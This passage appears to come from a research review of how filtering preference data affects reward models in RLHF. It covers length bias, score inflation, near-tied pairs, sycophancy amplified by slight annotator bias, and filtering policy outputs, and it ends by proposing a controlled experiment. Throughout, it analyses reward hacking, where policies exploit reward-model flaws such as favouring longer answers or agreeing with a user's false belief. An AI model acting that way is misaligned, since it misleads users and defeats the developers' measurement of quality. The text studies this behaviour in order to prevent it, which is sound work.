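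Researchers measure length more often than any other surface feature. Duan and colleagues used the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.49 for the plain reward model, 0.45 with a margin and 0.12 for the Bayesian one. Yet accuracy on these pairs rose only from 33.6% to about 36%, still below the 50% expected by chance. The Bayesian model had mostly stopped rewarding length but still preferred the worse response in nearly two thirds of pairs. A developer who checks only for length could miss whatever caused the remaining errors, perhaps the formatting.

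None of this shows that filtering makes a policy exploit length. Zhang and colleagues' result suggests otherwise, since the half of the data with the lowest loss, which should contain most of the easy pairs, produced the best policy. But GPT-4 judged those policies, and if it shares the reward model's bias toward long answers, it will rate this kind of reward hacking as an improvement. A simple check would be to report the average length of each policy's responses and compare responses of similar length.

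### Inflated scores and training without a KL penalty

Inflated reward gaps cause problems mainly when a developer filters the data but keeps the old β. Multiplying β by the inflation factor restores the old policy, but only if every gap has grown by that factor.

Wang and colleagues report reward inflation over two passes through HH-RLHF. The reward model's scores spread from roughly −5 to 10 after 1,000 steps to roughly −50 to 50 after 10,000, with no better separation between chosen and rejected responses. This may be less alarming than it sounds, because their plots pool responses to different prompts, and score differences between prompts don't affect the best policy. Measuring the inflation that does affect the policy would require comparing the scores of responses to the same prompt.

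They also trained policies with no KL penalty at all, to see how different reward models affect stability. Llama 2 7B was the starting point, and training ran for 2,000 steps. Besides the plain reward model, they used:

- one with a margin on every pair
- one with the labels flipped on 10% of pairs that the ten models had marked as wrong
- one with both the flipped labels and the margin
- one with soft labels on pairs whose average gap was negative, plus the margin

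The KL divergence rose quickly and erratically late in training with the plain reward model and with the margin alone, but it rose steadily with the other three. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each policy's responses with those of the policy trained with the plain reward model.

| Reward model | Harmful prompts, won / lost | Helpfulness prompts, won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 22% / 6% | 21% / 21% |
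| Flipped labels | 66% / 10% | 20% / 20% |
| Flipped labels and margin | 59% / 6% | 28% / 16% |
| Soft labels and margin | 69% / 7% | 24% / 16% |

Dealing with the suspicious labels made a large difference on harmful prompts. The helpfulness test used only 100 prompts, and even the best result, 28 wins to 16 losses, could be chance. The margin alone did little, as one would expect if the researchers ran the loss as printed, with the margin outside the log-sigmoid.

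These runs can't test whether inflated scores weaken the KL penalty, because they didn't use one. Without a penalty, the best policy writes the highest-scoring response whatever the scale of the scores, so wider gaps can only change how fast training reaches that policy. A steady KL divergence also doesn't measure quality. Wang and colleagues had no gold reward and did not compare the policies at equal KL divergence. Their results are good evidence that correcting bad labels improves a policy, but only indirect evidence about reward hacking.

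### Close calls between good responses

Late in training, when most of the policy's responses to a prompt are of similar quality, the reward model's errors matter more. Suppose real quality varies between responses with variance V, and the reward model's scores add independent errors with variance E. If both follow bell curves and the developer picks the highest-scoring response, the share of the score gain that reflects real quality is

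V / (V + E)

Suppose that early in training, the real quality of responses has variance V = 1 and the reward model's error has variance E = 0.25. Real quality then accounts for 80% of the variance in the score. If training shrinks V to 0.04 and E stays the same, that share drops to 14%. Picking the best of 16 responses then raises the score by 0.95 on average, but real quality by only 0.13.

A filter that removes near-ties could make this worse by increasing E for similar responses. If a reward model learned large gaps between nearly tied responses, as Chen and colleagues' DPO policies did after training only on clear pairs, the policy would optimize for those false differences.

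Wang and colleagues found that an ordinary reward model gave similar scores to responses from a policy that had moved away from its starting point. Their method, MetaRM, addresses this without new labels. Before each update, it temporarily adjusts the reward model to spread out its scores for several of the policy's current responses to the same prompt. It then calculates the ordinary loss on the original preference pairs with the adjusted parameters, and uses that gradient to update the unadjusted parameters.

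The experiment alternated between updating the reward model and training the policy, and GPT-4 compared each round's policy with the starting model. Over four rounds, the policy won 39%, 62%, 73% and 67% of comparisons on helpfulness, and 44%, 65%, 69% and 64% on harmlessness. Human evaluations showed much the same pattern. In the fourth round, the reward kept rising while the win rates fell, which is a sign of reward hacking.

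MetaRM pushes the scores of responses apart without information about which response is better. When the responses are equally good, their scores should be similar, so pushing them apart adds the kind of error that tied pairs in the training data would remove. None of these studies trained one reward model with near-ties and another without them and compared the gold reward late in training, so the danger of removing near-ties is plausible but unproven.

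### Small biases in the labels

Reward hacking can occur without careless labels. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study what happens when annotators slightly prefer responses that agree with a user's false belief. They prove that agreement becomes more common under the exact optimal policy whenever agreeing responses have a higher average exp(reward/β) than correcting ones. With light optimisation, the condition simplifies to agreeing responses having a higher average reward.

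If people choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the average score advantage of agreeing responses over correcting ones is the mean of the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), over every pairing of an agreeing response with a correcting one. Here p is the rate at which the agreeing response wins. A few strong preferences can therefore outweigh many mild ones. If agreement wins 60% of the time in nine pairs and 2% of the time in a tenth, it wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the mean log-odds are slightly negative.

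Suppose 52% of annotators prefer agreement in every such pair, which gives a gap of 0.08. Detecting a bias that small takes about 2,400 labels. If the starting model agrees with the false belief 30% of the time, the policy agrees this often:

| Labels used for the reward model | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Every label (gap 0.08) | 33% | 49% |
| Only pairs with three unanimous annotators (gap 0.24) | 41% | 83% |

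Filtering for annotator agreement therefore turns a bias that is barely visible in the labels into the policy's usual behaviour. Dropping pairs with small gaps would remove these pairs altogether, but, as with contested pairs, removing them would not make the reward model neutral.

Shapira and colleagues tested the amplification on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. Agreeing responses had the higher average score on about 30 to 40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

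This is strong evidence that optimisation amplifies a tilt in the scores. It does not show where the tilt came from, because the researchers did not control the labels used to train the public reward models. They derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would keep agreement from rising above the starting model's level. They have not tested this penalty, and it would require a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief.

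### Whether variety helps optimisation

If filtering for consensus can do harm, keeping varied preferences might help the policy. *To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, August 2026) offers some support, though in a very different setting. Kim and Choi trained simulated robots for 12 or 100 scripted users who each wanted a particular speed and, in some tests, a particular energy use or height. Each user had a separate reward model that was at least 90% accurate on held-out comparisons.

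Accuracy was not enough, because some users' reward models gave almost no learning signal when training started from a random policy. For a user who wanted a speed of 5, satisfaction stayed at 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, even after eight times as much training. Kim and Choi's method instead starts from a policy already trained for another user with an easier goal, then moves on to harder goals. Average satisfaction was 1.2 to 2.1 times that of the strongest alternative. Putting the users in a random order sharply reduced satisfaction for the hardest goals, so the order mattered as well as the variety.

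The measure of user satisfaction is a kind of gold reward. In a few cases, it fell while the robot trained on that user's own reward model, but rose when the same training started from a different policy. The drop could be reward hacking or failed optimisation, and we can't tell which without a plot of satisfaction against KL divergence.

The study gives another reason to record who gave each label, but it doesn't support putting contested pairs into a reward model that outputs a single score. Each scripted user had one consistent goal, and nobody has repeated the experiment with language models.

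### Filtering the policy's responses instead

Another option is to keep all the preference pairs and instead filter the policy's new responses after the reward model scores them. Shen and Zhang proposed this for code generation in 2024 and called it policy filtration. They found that their reward model was more reliable when its scores were very high or very low, so they dropped responses with middling scores before updating the policy.

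Filtering at this stage leaves the reward model's training data intact, including near-ties, and a developer can change the rule without retraining the reward model. Filtering helps most when the reward model's errors are among the middling scores. But a response the reward model badly overrates will have one of the highest scores, so the filter will keep it. If all the responses to a prompt are about equally good, keeping the top and bottom few selects the largest errors. Skipping prompts where the scores are close together would be safer.

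### The comparison still missing

No study here compares all the main treatments on the same data with a gold reward. The missing experiment would add three kinds of weak or wrong pair separately, each at several levels:

- Near-ties, which are pairs with almost equal gold rewards, labelled at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities.
- Errors, made by flipping labels on pairs with a clear winner.
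- Contested pairs, made with two gold rewards that firmly disagree. For example, 70% of the simulated annotators could follow one and 30% the other.

The researchers would compare eight methods on each version of the data: keeping every label, dropping a random subset of pairs, dropping pairs with small score gaps, removing disputed labels, flipping disputed labels, using soft labels, correcting for label noise, and predicting a distribution of scores. Every proxy reward model should start from the same language model and train for the same number of steps. Held-out models should provide the scores used for filtering.

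Three levels of each problem, eight treatments and three random seeds make 216 reward models. Best-of-N sampling would save compute because the responses don't depend on the proxy. The researchers could generate 1,000 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and calculate their gold rewards once, then reuse them for every proxy. This would cover KL divergences up to about 5.9. They could then run reinforcement learning on the few treatments that differ most, since it can move a policy much further from its starting point.

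The main result would be the gold reward at equal KL divergence, reported with response length. For contested pairs, the researchers should report both gold rewards, because averaging them could hide a large loss for the 30%.

Each possible cause of reward hacking should produce a different pattern. If the cause is memorised errors, removing flipped labels should raise the gold reward most at high KL divergence, and a second pass over the data should make the noisy proxies worse. If the cause is inflated scores, the treatments should differ at equal β and match at equal KL divergence. If reward models learn fine distinctions from near-ties, dropping those pairs should do little harm at first and lower the gold reward later, when the remaining responses are all good. If reward models learn shortcuts from easy contrasts, the responses should get longer as the filter gets stricter, even where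 length does not raise the gold reward.
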